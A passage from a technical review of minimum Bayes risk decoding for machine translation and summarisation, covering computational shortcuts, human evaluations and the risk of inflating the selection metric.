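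But they used small translation models and older metrics. In *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*, Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024) used an 8-billion-parameter language model and selected outputs with MetricX. For English-to-German translation, going from 32 to 256 samples raised the MetricX score from 76.4 to 77.2, while the COMET-22 score fell from 83.5 to 83.3. The extra samples may have improved only the score on the metric used for selection.

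### Whether duplicates count

If the model produces the same text twice, both copies should stay among the pseudo-references, because duplicates give more weight in the average to texts the model is more likely to produce.

Duplicate samples can change the winner. Suppose the model had produced translation 1 twice. Each copy scores 1 against the other, which raises its average to (1 + 0.82 + 0.78 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.75. Translation 2 averages (0.82 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 4, or about 0.72, and loses. Step 4 removes a sample's comparison with itself but keeps its comparison with an identical sample. Duplicates can still be removed from the candidates, because identical texts get identical averages over the same pseudo-references.

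The alternative to counting repeated samples is to keep one copy of each text and weight it by the model's probability. In *MBRS*, a software library for MBR decoding, Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on English–German translation, with COMET as the utility. Counting copies scored 83.9 on COMET and weighting scored 81.0. The probabilities of whole texts vary widely, so a few texts can get nearly all the weight. A text with a log-probability of −10 gets about 20 times the weight of one with −13. Soetedjo and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on the same test set, perhaps because they used normalised log-probabilities, which are much closer together.

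### What it costs

Scoring $N$ candidates against $M$ pseudo-references takes $N \times M$ metric calls. Using 1,024 samples as both candidates and pseudo-references takes over a million calls for one sentence. A metric that gives the same score when the candidate and pseudo-reference are swapped needs only half as many.

The time needed to score a pair depends on how the metric works. COMET encodes each text separately, so a program can encode 1,024 texts once and run only the small final network on each pair. BLEURT has to process each pair from scratch. On one GPU, Deguchi and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds per sentence to compute all the COMET scores. Scoring all the pairs with BLEURT would have taken more than 100 hours for the full test set, so they left that out. Scoring an eighth of the pairs with BLEURT took 39 seconds per sentence, which suggests about five minutes per sentence for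 all of them.

**Averaging the references.** Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, average the COMET vectors of all pseudo-references and score each candidate once against the result. If $f$ is COMET's final network, this replaces the average of the scores with the score of the average:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}_j, \mathbf{s}) \;\approx\; f\Big(\mathbf{h}, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\mathbf{r}_j, \mathbf{s}\Big)$$

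Comparing each candidate with the average of the pseudo-reference vectors makes the work grow with $N + M$ instead of $N \times M$. The result can differ from the average of the separate scores because $f$ is not linear. If each vector were a single number, a candidate at 2 would be 1 away from pseudo-references at 1 and 3, but 0 away from their average. The method can therefore give a high score to a candidate that lies between the pseudo-references without being close to any of them. A safer version uses the averaged vector only to pick the best 20 candidates, then compares those with every pseudo-reference. BLEURT has no separate vector for the reference, so this shortcut doesn't work with it.

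To prune weak candidates, Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, first score all candidates against eight pseudo-references when the metric is COMET. Their method then resamples those eight with replacement 500 times and counts how often each candidate does at least as well as the current leader. This reuses existing scores, so it takes no new metric calls. The method drops candidates that match or beat the leader in 1% of resamples or fewer. It then doubles the number of pseudo-references and repeats the process until it reaches 256 or only one candidate is left. In the example above, it would drop translation 4 early, because translation 2 scores higher against both translation 1 and translation 3.

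For German to English, pruning reduced the COMET calls per sentence from about 65,000 to 3,800. The pruned method chose the same output as the full method 85% of the time. Where they differed, bilingual readers preferred the full method's choice in 48 cases and the pruned method's in 42, with 35 ties.

**Completing the matrix.** Trabelsi and colleagues compute a random subset of the scores and estimate the rest. This works if the matrix is close to low-rank, meaning that a few numbers per row and column are enough to reconstruct it. In the simplest case, each row is a multiple of every other row. Suppose the score of translation 4 against translation 3 is missing. Translation 4 scores 0.45 against translation 2, and translation 1 scores 0.82 against it, a ratio of 0.55. Translation 1 scores 0.78 against translation 3, so the estimate is 0.55 × 0.78, or about 0.43, compared with a true score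 of 0.42.

In general, the method gives each candidate a short vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ and each pseudo-reference a short vector $\mathbf{y}_j$, and minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{known}} \big(m_{ij} - \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|\mathbf{y}_j\|^2\Big)$$

where $m_{ij}$ is a known score and $\lambda$ keeps the vectors small. It holds one set of vectors fixed while it solves for the other, then switches, and repeats.

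Trabelsi and colleagues report that the largest singular value (the strength of the main pattern) is on average more than 20 times the next one, which they give as evidence that the matrices are low-rank. This evidence is weaker than it seems because any matrix of similar positive numbers has one dominant singular value, but the choice of output depends on the small differences between rows.

With 128 samples and a sixteenth of the scores, matrix completion reached 83.63 on COMET-22 for English to German, against 83.52 for the full matrix. However, drawing only 32 samples also scored 83.52, with the same number of metric calls and a quarter as many samples to generate. In a similar comparison with 256 samples, human raters gave completion fewer error points than the smaller pool (1.37 against 1.57) but more than the full matrix (1.17), though they rated only 65 passages. Soetedjo and colleagues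 use the same low-rank structure to reduce metric overfitting.

Deguchi and colleagues ran all of these shortcuts on English–German translation with COMET and 1,024 samples:

| Method | Time per sentence | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.62 s | 83.9 | 58.7 |
| Averaged references | 0.33 s | 83.0 | 58.1 |
| 64 groups of references, each averaged | 0.36 s | 83.8 | 58.3 |
| Pruning | 0.36 s | 83.9 | 58.7 |
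| Completion from an eighth of the scores | 0.57 s | 83.8 | 58.7 |

Pruning looks like the best choice here because it loses no quality and works with any metric. With BLEURT, pruning took 3.3 seconds per sentence and completion took 39. The savings also depend on the software and hardware. In Vamvas and Sennrich's tests, computing the full COMET matrix took 23 seconds per sentence, and averaging the references cut that to about one second.

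These times exclude generating the samples, which often takes longer than scoring them when the language model is big. In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) timed the whole process for three language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and up to 512 samples per sentence. Pruning and matrix completion made it only 1% to 5% faster.

Chen and colleagues' method generates eight samples at a time and tracks the highest average score. After every eight batches, it stops if that score has varied by no more than 0.001 over those batches. This made the process 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast, with almost no change in automatic scores. They did not collect human ratings.

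### When swapping the texts changes the score

With BLEURT and COMET, swapping the two texts can change the score. MBR decoding needs $u(h, r)$, the score of candidate $h$ against reference $r$, but a program that swaps the texts scores the other samples with $h$ as the reference. This mistake is easy to make because Eikema and Aziz write the reference first in their formulas, while most other researchers write the candidate first.

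Sakai and colleagues asked in July 2026 whether the reverse score might also be useful. They divide every score in the matrix by the total, so the entries add up to 1 and behave like joint probabilities of a candidate and a pseudo-reference. Each entry then equals $P(h_i \mid r_j)\,P(r_j)$. Here $P(r_j)$ is the pseudo-reference's share of the total, which is larger for texts that resemble many candidates. In the example above, translation 2 has a share of 0.28 and translation 4 has 0.17.

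They borrow the noisy-channel idea from older translation systems, which used Bayes' rule to combine probabilities in both directions. Their version scores a candidate by

$$\sum_{j} \sqrt{P(r_j \mid h_i)^{\alpha}\, P(h_i)^{\beta}\, P(h_i \mid r_j)^{\gamma}\, P(r_j)^{\delta}}$$

where $P(r_j \mid h_i)$ comes from the reverse score $u(r_j, h_i)$. The four exponents control how much each part counts. Sakai and colleagues identify ordinary MBR decoding with $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and $\gamma = \delta = 1$, on the grounds that the square root doesn't affect the ranking. But a root inside a sum can affect it, just as squaring the scores did in the previous section. As written, the formula gives the ordinary rule when $\gamma = \delta = 2$.

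They tried nine values from 0 to 2 for each exponent, with BLEU, chrF, COMET and BERTScore as utilities. The tests covered English paired with German, Japanese and Chinese, in both directions and on two years of WMT data, with 256 samples per sentence. They also ran BERTScore on three summarisation datasets and two image-captioning datasets.

Putting more weight on the reverse score worsened results for BLEU and chrF, and for COMET once $\alpha$ passed 0.25. Decision theory predicts this, since expected utility does not include the reverse score. Results with BERTScore, however, improved until $\alpha$ reached about 1.25 to 1.5. BERTScore's F1 is the same in both directions, so the reverse score adds no information, and the improvement must come from how the formula rescales and weights the scores.

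A larger $\delta$, which gives more weight to pseudo-references that resemble many candidates, helped BLEU and BERTScore but had mixed effects on COMET and chrF. The candidate's own term, $P(h_i)$, made little difference for COMET and BERTScore. Each metric's patterns were similar across translation, summarisation and captioning.

The practical benefit looks small. Sakai and colleagues applied the exponents that worked best for English–German translation on the 2022 test set to the 2023 set. Using chrF for both selection and evaluation, they raised the score from 50.05 to 50.18.

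## What the method gains in translation and summarisation

The best evidence for MBR decoding comes from translation, where professional translators have graded the outputs it selects. Freitag and colleagues ran the first such test of MBR with neural metrics in 2021.

### BLEURT against beam search

The experiment used a model with 375 million parameters, trained on about 57 million sentence pairs in English and German. For each test sentence, the model produced one translation by beam search and 1,000 unbiased samples. MBR decoding then chose among the samples using BLEU, chrF, YiSi or one of two versions of BLEURT as the utility function. The newer BLEURT was also trained on random sentence pairs so that it would give low scores to the very bad translations found in a pool of unbiased samples.

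Nine professional translators marked the errors. A major error counts 5 points and most minor errors count 1, so lower scores are better:

| Translation | Errors, English–German | Errors, German–English | BLEU, English–German | Log-probability, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 0.388 | 0.447 | 31.5 | −38.0 |
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 | 34.3 | −11.5 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 | 34.7 | −11.2 |
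| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 | 34.2 | −13.2 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 | 34.2 | −11.4 |
| MBR with older BLEURT | 1.571 | 0.302 | 29.2 | −18.7 |
| MBR with newer BLEURT | 1.661 | 0.272 | 25.4 | −24.4 |

Choosing translations with BLEURT lowered the error score by 18–23% for English–German and by 12–21% for German–English, but only the English–German improvements were statistically significant. For German–English, beam search already made so few errors that there was little left to improve, and the human translation ranked last because it contained critical errors.

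The translations chosen with BLEURT were much less probable than the beam search output, and their BLEU scores were up to nine points lower, so anyone judging the experiment by BLEU would have rejected the best method. They also used different words, which Freitag and colleagues measured by computing BLEU between pairs of outputs, where a higher score means more shared wording. Beam search output scored 77.0 against the translations chosen with BLEU, but only 39.8 against those chosen with the newer BLEURT. Two human translations of the same text scored about 31 against each other.

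BLEU, chrF and YiSi give higher scores to translations that match the pseudo-references, and the most common wording is the most likely to match. MBR decoding with these metrics therefore tends to return something close to the beam search output, and translators' ratings of it were mixed. Translations chosen with YiSi had 20% more error points than beam search for English–German, but 11% fewer for German–English. This is a reason for caution with BERTScore, which compares embeddings in much the same way, though Freitag and colleagues did not test it. In the English–German tests by Soetedjo and colleagues, choosing with BERTScore gave a COMET score of about 75.1, the same as without MBR decoding.

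For English–German, the newer BLEURT reduced several kinds of major error. Unsuitable terminology fell from 151 cases to 98, awkward style from 66 to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7.

The pool of samples was a better guide for choosing a translation than one human translation. Freitag and colleagues had two human translations of each English sentence and ranked the 1,000 samples by their BLEURT score against the first. The MBR choice had a median rank of 8, the sample closest to the second human translation had a median rank of 18, and the beam search output would have ranked 181st. One translator's wording is partly a matter of taste, and averaging over many pseudo-references makes the result less dependent on any single wording.

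These gains depend on a good model. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German test, MBR decoding with the larger model raised professional translators' ratings from 4.47 to 4.67 out of 6. When they repeated the test with a model of 93 million parameters, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators rated its output at 3.55, well below the 4.31 they gave beam search.

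### Language models as translators

General-purpose language models make different mistakes from dedicated translation systems, and some answer in the wrong language. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, tested MBR decoding with COMET on ChatGPT and on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and Alpaca. When LLaMA translated English into Ukrainian with greedy decoding, 31.6% of its outputs were in another language, usually English. Choosing among 50 samples reduced this to 12.1%. They also measured how often a tiny change in the source, such as a misspelled word, produced a drastically different translation. For LLaMA's Ukrainian translations, this rate fell from 21.2% to 7.4%.

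ChatGPT gained less. Using COMET to choose among 50 samples raised its BLEURT scores over near-greedy decoding by 1.0 to 2.0 points for translation out of English and by 0.3 to 0.5 points for translation into English. These gains are at least not an artefact of choosing and grading with the same metric. Farinhas and colleagues collected no human ratings.

Their LLaMA results also bear on the failure of Freitag's small model. With unbiased samples, MBR decoding raised LLaMA's English–German BLEURT score by only 0.9 points over greedy decoding, about as much as it had for the small model. With a lower temperature and nucleus sampling, the gain was 7.0 points. Weaker models probably need a sampler that removes the worst outputs before MBR decoding can help.

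Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva (2025), in *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding*, tested four newer models on transcripts of TED talks in six languages. The models translated one passage at a time and could see up to five earlier passages with their translations. BLEU chose among 50 samples, and COMET was one of the metrics used to grade the results:

| Model | COMET, greedy | COMET, MBR with BLEU |
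|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-13B | 79.6 | 86.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 78.7 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4 | 85.2 |

The gains for the first two models look suspiciously large. TowerInstruct's BLEU score also rose from 21.0 to 33.0, which suggests something was wrong with its greedy outputs. Mohammed and colleagues did not try beam search, which might have closed part of the gap. Qwen3, the best of the four under greedy decoding, gained only 0.8 points.

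Volunteers who spoke the languages also compared 25 pairs of translations per language without knowing which was which. They generally preferred the MBR choice, especially when the two translations differed a lot in meaning. On a separate set of documents in Brazilian Portuguese, MBR decoding improved TowerInstruct's handling of pronouns and of formal and informal address. This makes sense if the model usually gets such details right but sometimes gets them wrong.

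Other recent work uses best-of-N, so it shows that the samples include better translations, but not that MBR decoding would find them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) found gains for Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters in languages with plenty of training data, and human raters confirmed the gains for English–Japanese. With enough samples, a small model could match a larger model's single translation, but the larger model generally did better for the same amount of computing.

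Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, found that choosing between just two samples substantially raised scores for Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini. They also repeatedly asked the model to improve its own translation. Annotators found the best of 30 such versions more fluent but less accurate than the best of 30 independent samples, so rewriting may be a risky way to generate candidates when accuracy matters most.

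None of these studies used a model close to the 2026 frontier. Such a model may well gain little, since ChatGPT and Qwen3 gained less than weaker models did.

### Why the most central translation tends to be a good one

Suppose a sentence has ten details to convey. Each sample gets each detail wrong one time in five, and always in a different way. Let the utility be the share of details that two texts render alike. In a large pool, a correct detail then matches 80% of the samples and a wrong one matches almost none, so a candidate with $k$ errors has an expected utility of about

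$$0.8 \times \left(1 - \frac{k}{10}\right)$$

An average sample has two errors and scores 0.64, while a sample without errors scores 0.80. Only about 11% of samples have no errors, but a pool of 32 has a 97% chance of containing at least one, and MBR decoding will choose it. This is like taking a majority vote on every detail and keeping the sample that matches the majority most often.

Scoring each output against the other samples works only if the source determines the details, so that correct samples agree, and the errors differ from sample to sample. It can fail when most samples share an error, such as the same mistranslation of "mit Ansage".

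Translations also differ in ways that aren't errors. BLEU treats an unusual but correct word much like a mistake, because few pseudo-references contain it. BLEURT can recognise a paraphrase and deduct less, so the ranking depends more on actual errors. This probably explains why BLEURT could choose improbable translations that professionals liked.

Freitag and colleagues used two early reference-free versions of COMET to choose from the same 1,000 samples without comparing the samples with each other. Translators rated these choices 4.05 and 3.44 out of 6, below both beam search and MBR decoding with BLEURT. Some of the chosen texts had nothing to do with the source, so they would have matched few of the other samples.

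Reference-free metrics have improved since then. Farinhas and colleagues found that choosing translations with CometKiwi, a later metric of this kind, often worked about as well as MBR decoding. It also left fewer of LLaMA's German translations in the wrong language, 1.3% compared with 6.4% for MBR decoding.

### How much human answers vary

One can measure whether a source fixes the details of the output by asking several people to do the same task. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much two people's responses to the same input differed in words, grammar and meaning. They used four datasets: translations, simplified sentences, stories and conversational replies.

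Translations and simplifications varied little. Conversation replies varied most in words, grammar and meaning, and many pairs of replies had no words in common. Stories were similar to one another in grammar, but their variation in words and meaning was closer to that of conversation replies.

Giulianelli and colleagues trace the variation to two choices a writer makes, first what to communicate and then how to word it. The source sentence almost completely determines what a translator communicates, but someone replying in a conversation can ask a question, agree or make a request. The measured gap may be somewhat too wide, because some annotators wrote up to three replies to the same conversation and could have made them different on purpose.

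Models can exaggerate the difference in variety between translations and dialogue replies. On a word-distance scale from 0 to 1, samples from a small translation model were on average 0.25 closer to one another than human translations were, while samples from a dialogue model were 0.06 further apart than human replies. In one example, ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, but all ten samples contained "vorsichtig reagiert". Such agreement makes an odd sample easy to spot, but MBR decoding can't choose any of the other five wordings because none is among the samples.

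### Summaries, simplified articles and captions

Summarisation seems to fall between translation and conversation, though Giulianelli and colleagues did not study it, because the article fixes the facts but the writer chooses which ones to include. MBR decoding favours a summary containing the points that appear in most samples. This is useful if the model's samples usually include the important points, but it tends to exclude summaries with an unusual angle.

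Jinnai (2025), in *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport*, tested this on 300 CNN/DailyMail news articles and 300 Japanese Wikipedia articles. The task for the Wikipedia articles was to write a short summary for children and language learners. Llama 3.1 8B generated 32 samples for each article. The utility function was SentBERT rather than BERTScore. SentBERT turns each text into a single vector and takes the cosine between two vectors.

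On the news articles, MBR decoding had a ROUGE score of 17.58, compared with 16.32 for beam search. On the Wikipedia articles the scores were 25.39 and 16.39, a gap large enough to suggest that beam search produced very poor summaries for many of them. Jinnai also tested image captions, using a similarity metric built on the CLIP image-and-text model. On three sets of 200 images, MBR decoding raised METEOR scores by 0.1, 0.8 and 1.7 points.

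These results are encouraging but much weaker evidence than the translators' error marks. Jinnai warns that ROUGE and METEOR correlate poorly with human judgement, and he collected no human ratings. Soetedjo and colleagues found metric overfitting in both summarisation and translation, so a higher score on the metric used for selection would be even weaker evidence.

### Long documents

The case for MBR decoding gets weaker as texts get longer, even in translation. In the example with ten details, a pool of 32 samples almost always contains a text without errors. With 100 details, the average sample has 20 errors and the best of 32 has about 12. MBR decoding can only choose a whole text, so it can't combine a good opening from one sample with a good ending from another. Choosing passage by passage, as Mohammed and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem where the task allows it.

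Long texts also differ more in structure. Professional translators between Japanese and English often reorder and merge sentences, so two good translations may not correspond sentence by sentence.

Jinnai's remedy is to compare two documents as sets of sentences. Each document has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its sentences. A program then works out how to move the weight from the candidate's sentences to the pseudo-reference's sentences at the lowest total cost, where moving weight between similar sentences is cheap. This lowest cost is the Wasserstein distance. With $m$ sentences $h_i$ in the candidate, $n$ sentences $r_j$ in the pseudo-reference and a sentence-level metric $u_s$ that runs from 0 to 1, the utility is

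$$u(h, r) = 1 - \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\big(1 - u_s(h_i, r_j)\big), \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}, \quad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the weight moved from $h_i$ to $r_j$, which can't be negative.

Suppose two documents have two sentences each, with these similarities:

| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| $h_2$ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

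Comparing the sentences in order gives (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25. The optimal plan moves all of $h_1$'s weight to $r_2$ and all of $h_2$'s weight to $r_1$, for a utility of (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A sentence's weight can also be split, as when "I like cats and dogs" is matched half to "I like cats" and half to "I like dogs". This matching is stricter than BERTScore's greedy matching, because a document that repeats one good sentence three times can't match all three copies to a single sentence in a longer pseudo-reference.

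Jinnai tried six versions, which differ in whether sentences can split their weight, whether longer sentences weigh more and whether an extra term spreads the weight more widely. The test was to translate WMT24 documents with Llama 3.1 8B and 32 samples, using MetricX as the sentence-level metric:

| Method | English–Japanese | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 61.57 | 79.07 |
| Ordinary MBR with COMET-22 | 60.55 | 80.92 |
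| Ordinary MBR with MetricX | 68.81 | 82.02 |
| Best of the six versions | 75.29 | 83.77 |

The two best scores come from different versions, and in each language pair one of the six did worse than ordinary MBR decoding with MetricX. The evaluation metric, a larger MetricX model combined with the Wasserstein distance, is also very close to what the method optimises. BLEU scores did not improve in the same way, and for the version that Jinnai used in most of his tests, they were slightly lower than for ordinary MBR decoding in both language pairs.

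When asked to translate into Japanese, Llama often summarised the English document instead, so its texts averaged 642 characters, against 861 for the human translations. Ordinary MBR decoding chose texts averaging 714 characters, but the same Wasserstein version chose texts averaging only 634. The rise in the MetricX score therefore probably did not come from more complete translations.

For news summaries, the method raised the ROUGE score from 17.58 to 18.23, or to 18.88 when it gave longer sentences more weight. For image captions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the method's choices on all three datasets, but their METEOR scores were slightly lower than those from ordinary MBR decoding.

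Jinnai also checked how well the new measure ranks translation systems. When combined with BERTScore, the measure had a correlation of 0.955 with human ratings on the WMT23 English–German data, compared with 0.891 for scoring segments separately. On Hebrew–English, the correlation fell from 0.894 to 0.714, and Jinnai has no explanation for the drop.

The method took more than four times as long as ordinary MBR decoding with the same number of samples. It also ignores sentence order. In "Bob likes cats. Charles likes dogs. He always takes pictures of them", the last sentence refers to Charles and dogs. Swapping the first two sentences makes it refer to Bob and cats, but the method treats both versions as identical.

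## Checking whether the selected outputs are better or only score higher

Many of the reported gains from MBR decoding are in automatic scores. If the same metric is used to choose and evaluate the outputs, the score will almost always rise, even if the outputs are no better. Metric overfitting is a rise in the selection metric without a similar rise in other measures of quality.

### Why the selection metric cannot confirm the gain

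Choosing the highest-scoring output also selects for metric errors that raise its score. If a metric scores 100 equally good translations with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 5 points above the average without being any better.

Grading with a second metric helps only if that metric makes different errors from the first. If its errors have the same spread as the first metric's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, it will show a false gain of about 2.5 points. If the errors are unrelated, it will correctly show no gain on average.

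MBR decoding compares candidates with pseudo-references, while researchers usually grade the selected output against a human reference, so some of the metric's errors differ between selection and grading. But an error that depends only on the candidate, such as a bonus for formal wording, raises both scores.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) chose among 128 translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs. For every reference-based metric they tried, the translations chosen with that metric scored highest on it.

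Researchers still use the same metric to select outputs and grade them. In October 2026, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, in *When is more search useful?*, used COMET-22 for both while studying which sentences gain most from a larger pool of candidates. This was deliberate, because they wanted to predict the selection score, and they warn that the gains may not carry over to other metrics. The model's uncertainty about its next tokens correlated with the gain at 0.57 to 0.69 when COMET-22 both selected and graded the outputs, but at only 0.35 to 0.43 when CometKiwi selected them and COMET-22 graded them.

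### Blind spots that selection and training exposed

Some metric errors are systematic, and researchers have found several by looking at the outputs a metric rates highest. The findings below date from 2021 to 2023 and concern particular versions of the metrics, so they are a guide to what to check but may not apply to every current metric.

In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested BLEU, chrF and METEOR, but no neural metrics. For German to French, the human references averaged 20.2 tokens. MBR decoding chose translations averaging 20.9 tokens with a version of chrF that favours recall, and 18.0 with a version that favours precision. Combining the scores from both directions, which should balance recall and precision, still produced translations that were too short, at about 19.4 tokens.

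The selected translations also overused common words, though less than beam search output did. Neural metrics, which can recognise paraphrases, may have less of this bias.

Favouring agreement also helped in these tests. When about 10% of the training examples were untranslated copies of the source, around half of the beam search outputs were copies. MBR decoding reduced that share to under 10% because copies resembled few of the other samples.

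Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied two early COMET models on English and German. They found several cases where COMET selected a translation with a wrong number or name, even though most of the samples had the right one. In one case, the source gave 1970 as the year a musician left his band, but the selected translation gave 1980.

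They then checked the numbers in all the selected translations. About 4.4% were wrong with BLEU as the utility, 4.6% with chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words), 7.2% with the COMET model wmt20-comet-da, and 16.6% with wmt21-comet-mqm.

To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich altered one detail of a human translation at a time and measured the drop in its average wmt20-comet-da score, using 100 samples as pseudo-references. The score fell by an average of 0.037 when they altered a number and 0.068 when they altered a name, compared with 0.232 for an ordinary noun. The pattern was similar when they used human references instead of samples, so poor pseudo-references were not the main cause.

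Retraining COMET on about 61,000 examples with deliberate mistakes in numbers and names helped only partly. The selected translations still had more mismatched numbers than beam search output in both translation directions. COMET-22 is newer than both versions of COMET tested, so these error rates may not apply to it. The translation models were also small, and a better model would produce fewer candidates with wrong numbers.

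In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English–German translation model to maximise its score on BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT. The model began to produce the same garbled German hotel review for unrelated sentences, returning one version for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386.

The review praises the hotel's location and staff. BLEURT-20 scored it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing someone sunshine. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which probably made the review easy to produce. They saw a similar collapse in translation from English to Chinese, but not in translation into English.

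This is less dangerous for MBR decoding than for training, because an ordinary model will almost never sample a hotel review as the translation of an unrelated sentence. But if one were among the candidates, BLEURT-20 might well select it.

### How much of the gain do other metrics share?

In September 2026, Soetedjo and colleagues measured metric overfitting on the WMT22 English–German test set. They used a translation model with 418 million parameters and 256 candidates, which also served as pseudo-references. The table shows how much each score changed compared with epsilon-sampled outputs without MBR decoding:

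| Selected with | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

Each metric rose most when it was also the selection metric. Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that MBR decoding inflates the selection metric to the detriment of the others. In one of their examples, selecting by chrF produced a translation that used the odd word "postponieren" for "postpone" instead of the usual German "verschieben". The chrF score rose by 1.4 points, but the COMET score fell by 1.0.

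The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Selecting outputs with COMET also raised every other metric except BLEU. BERTScore rose about half as much as it did when outputs were selected with BERTScore, and even chrF, which matches characters, rose. Soetedjo and colleagues also average the standardised scores of all the metrics not used for selection, and with 256 pseudo-references this average rose for all five utilities.

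The fall in BLEU is weak evidence of harm, since BLEU also fell in Freitag and colleagues' experiment, where translators marked fewer errors in the translations selected using BLEURT.

So part of the gain is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the table. BLEURT and CometKiwi may share some of COMET's errors. The comparison is also with sampled outputs, and beam search might have achieved some of the same improvement. Soetedjo and colleagues collected no human ratings.

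### What human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues collected human ratings, and the results were much less favourable than the automatic scores. For each of six language pairs, raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages. The same rater marked every translation of a given passage, so that differences in strictness between raters would not affect the comparison.

Choosing with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English, even though other neural metrics rated the selected translations significantly better. For two of the language pairs, the ratings are also available by type of text. Lower scores are better, and the last column is an ensemble, a combination of several metrics:

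| Type of text | Greedy | COMET-22 | MetricX | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, English–German | 1.95 | 1.99 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| User reviews, English–German | 3.66 | 3.90 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| Social media, English–German | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Speech, English–German | 3.59 | 2.97 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| News, Chinese–English | 3.56 | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| User reviews, Chinese–English | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
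| Manuals, Chinese–English | 1.70 | 2.01 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

COMET-22 did better than greedy decoding on three types of text and worse on four, so there is little sign of a real gain.

In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller says "not yet". MetricX and xCOMET both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The sentence reads well, and xCOMET gave it a perfect score, but the rater marked it as a serious accuracy error. MetricX compared the candidates only with the pseudo-references here, but xCOMET also had the Chinese source, so access to the source did not prevent the mistake.

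Kovacs and colleagues suggest that single metrics mainly improve fluency. Older translation models had plenty of room to become more fluent, which could explain why Freitag and colleagues found clear gains. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and for most language pairs the selected translations had more accuracy errors than the greedy ones. This explanation is plausible and fits the smaller gains for stronger models in other studies. But Kovacs and colleagues used one model and one rater per passage, and they did not have human raters evaluate BLEURT's choices.

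### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to develop a system and to evaluate it. This includes using a metric to choose training data or outputs, but the paper found that choosing outputs with MBR decoding distorts scores more than choosing training data does.

The main test used Tower-v2, a language model for translation, with 20 candidates per passage. For English to Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. BLEURT also fell slightly, while xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi improved, so whether the chosen translations appeared better depended on the metric used to grade them.

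COMET and chrF moved in the same direction in about 63% of individual passages, but in about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. COMET scores were distorted in a similar way, though less, when outputs were chosen with BLEURT, so COMET is not an independent check on those outputs.

LLM judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues used two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, as utility functions for Chinese to English. Higher scores are better in every column:

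| Selected with | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.8 | 81.6 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.9 | 82.3 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 47.0 | 80.8 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.2 | 81.0 | 3.66 | −4.86 |
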